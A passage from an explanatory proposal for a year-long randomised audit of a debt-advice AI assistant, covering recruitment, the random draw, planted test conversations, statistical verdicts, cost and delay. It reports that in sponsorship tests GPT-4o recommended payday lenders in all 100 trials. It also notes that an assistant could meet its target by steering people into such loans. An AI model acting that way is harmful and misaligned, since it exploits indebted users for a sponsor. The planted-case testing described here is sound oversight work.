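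2. **Recruitment (months 1 and 2).** Debt charities help to recruit 20,000 adults who don't yet use the assistant. Each one agrees that a credit agency may report their overdue bills and new loans to the auditor under a code. All of them get a link to free advice from a person.
3. **Random draw (month 3).** The auditor invites 10,000 of them to sign up and gives the developer a list of the other 10,000, whom it must turn away for six months. The developer doesn't learn whom the auditor invited. People in the control group can use anything else, including other chatbots.
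4. **Use (months 3 to 9).** The developer updates the product as usual and logs each change. It could freeze a version for the participants only if it knew who they were, and then it could also treat them better than other customers.
5. **Planted cases (months 3 to 9).** Testers with ordinary accounts pose as people in debt in 300 conversations, to see whether the assistant ever recommends a payday lender. In the sponsorship tests, GPT-4o did so in all 100 trials. The auditor reports any such case but doesn't treat a clean result as proof of safety.
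6. **Outcomes (month 10).** The credit agency reports on everyone in the draw, whether or not they used the assistant. The analyst doesn't know which group is which.
7. **Verdict (months 11 and 12).** The developer has two weeks to correct factual errors. The auditor then publishes the result, the code and the sealed list.

With 10,000 people in each group and about 30% of the control group overdue, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.25 percentage points either side of the estimate. The verdict depends on where the interval lies relative to the promised 3 points.

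| Overdue with the offer | Overdue without it | Reduction, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 5 points (3.8 to 6.2) | Confirmed |
| 28% | 30% | 2 points (0.7 to 3.3) | Undecided |
| 29% | 30% | 1 point (−0.3 to 2.3) | Refuted |

An observed reduction of less than about 1.7 points would refute the claim. If the assistant has no effect, the audit will refute the claim more than 99% of the time. If the true reduction is 5 points, the audit will confirm the claim about 90% of the time. In the middle row, the assistant almost certainly helps, but the auditor can't tell whether it helps as much as the developer promised.

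The claim also fails if significantly more people in the group offered the assistant have taken out a high-cost loan. An assistant could clear someone's overdue bills by steering them to a payday lender, and that would count as a success on the main outcome.

The verdict expires a year after the credit agency's report, or earlier if the developer introduces a model that wasn't in the log. The developer can keep the verdict in force by running a randomised comparison of the new version with the old one. In the confirmed case, the worst plausible reduction was 3.8 points, so the comparison would have to rule out the new version being more than 0.8 points worse.

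### Cost and delay

Suppose recruitment, payments to participants and credit data cost $60 a person, and staff cost another $600,000. The audit then costs

20,000 × $60 + $600,000 = $1.8 million.

If two million subscribers each pay $5 a month, the product earns $120 million a year and the audit costs 1.5% of that. For a start-up with 20,000 subscribers paying the same price, the audit would cost more than a year's revenue. The objection about cost therefore applies mainly to small developers. A small developer could share a trial and its control group with others that make similar products, or limit itself to a claim that a smaller trial can test. Detecting a 10-point reduction in overdue bills, for example, takes far fewer participants than detecting a 3-point reduction.

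Delay is harder to deal with. The verdict comes a year after registration, which is too late for buyers who have to decide in the second month, and the developer may have replaced the model two or three times by then. Faster analysis would save only a few weeks, because six months of that year are spent waiting to see whether people fall behind on their bills.

The auditor can assign new people continuously so that it doesn't have to start each audit from scratch. If it assigns about 3,300 every month, after the first year it can report each month on the latest 20,000 whose six months are up. The results will always describe the assistant as it was some months ago, but the delay won't grow, and a harmful update will eventually show up in the results. Enrolling about 40,000 people a year would cost about $2.4 million before staff, so only a large developer or a regulator could pay for it.

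A verdict that arrives after the product has changed also has some value. If three successive versions of an assistant fail to reduce overdue debt, a buyer has good reason to doubt the developer's claims about the fourth. A developer that expects an audit also has a reason to promise only what it expects to deliver. Neither of these benefits helps people who were harmed during the audit, so planted cases and monitoring are still necessary to catch dangerous advice early.
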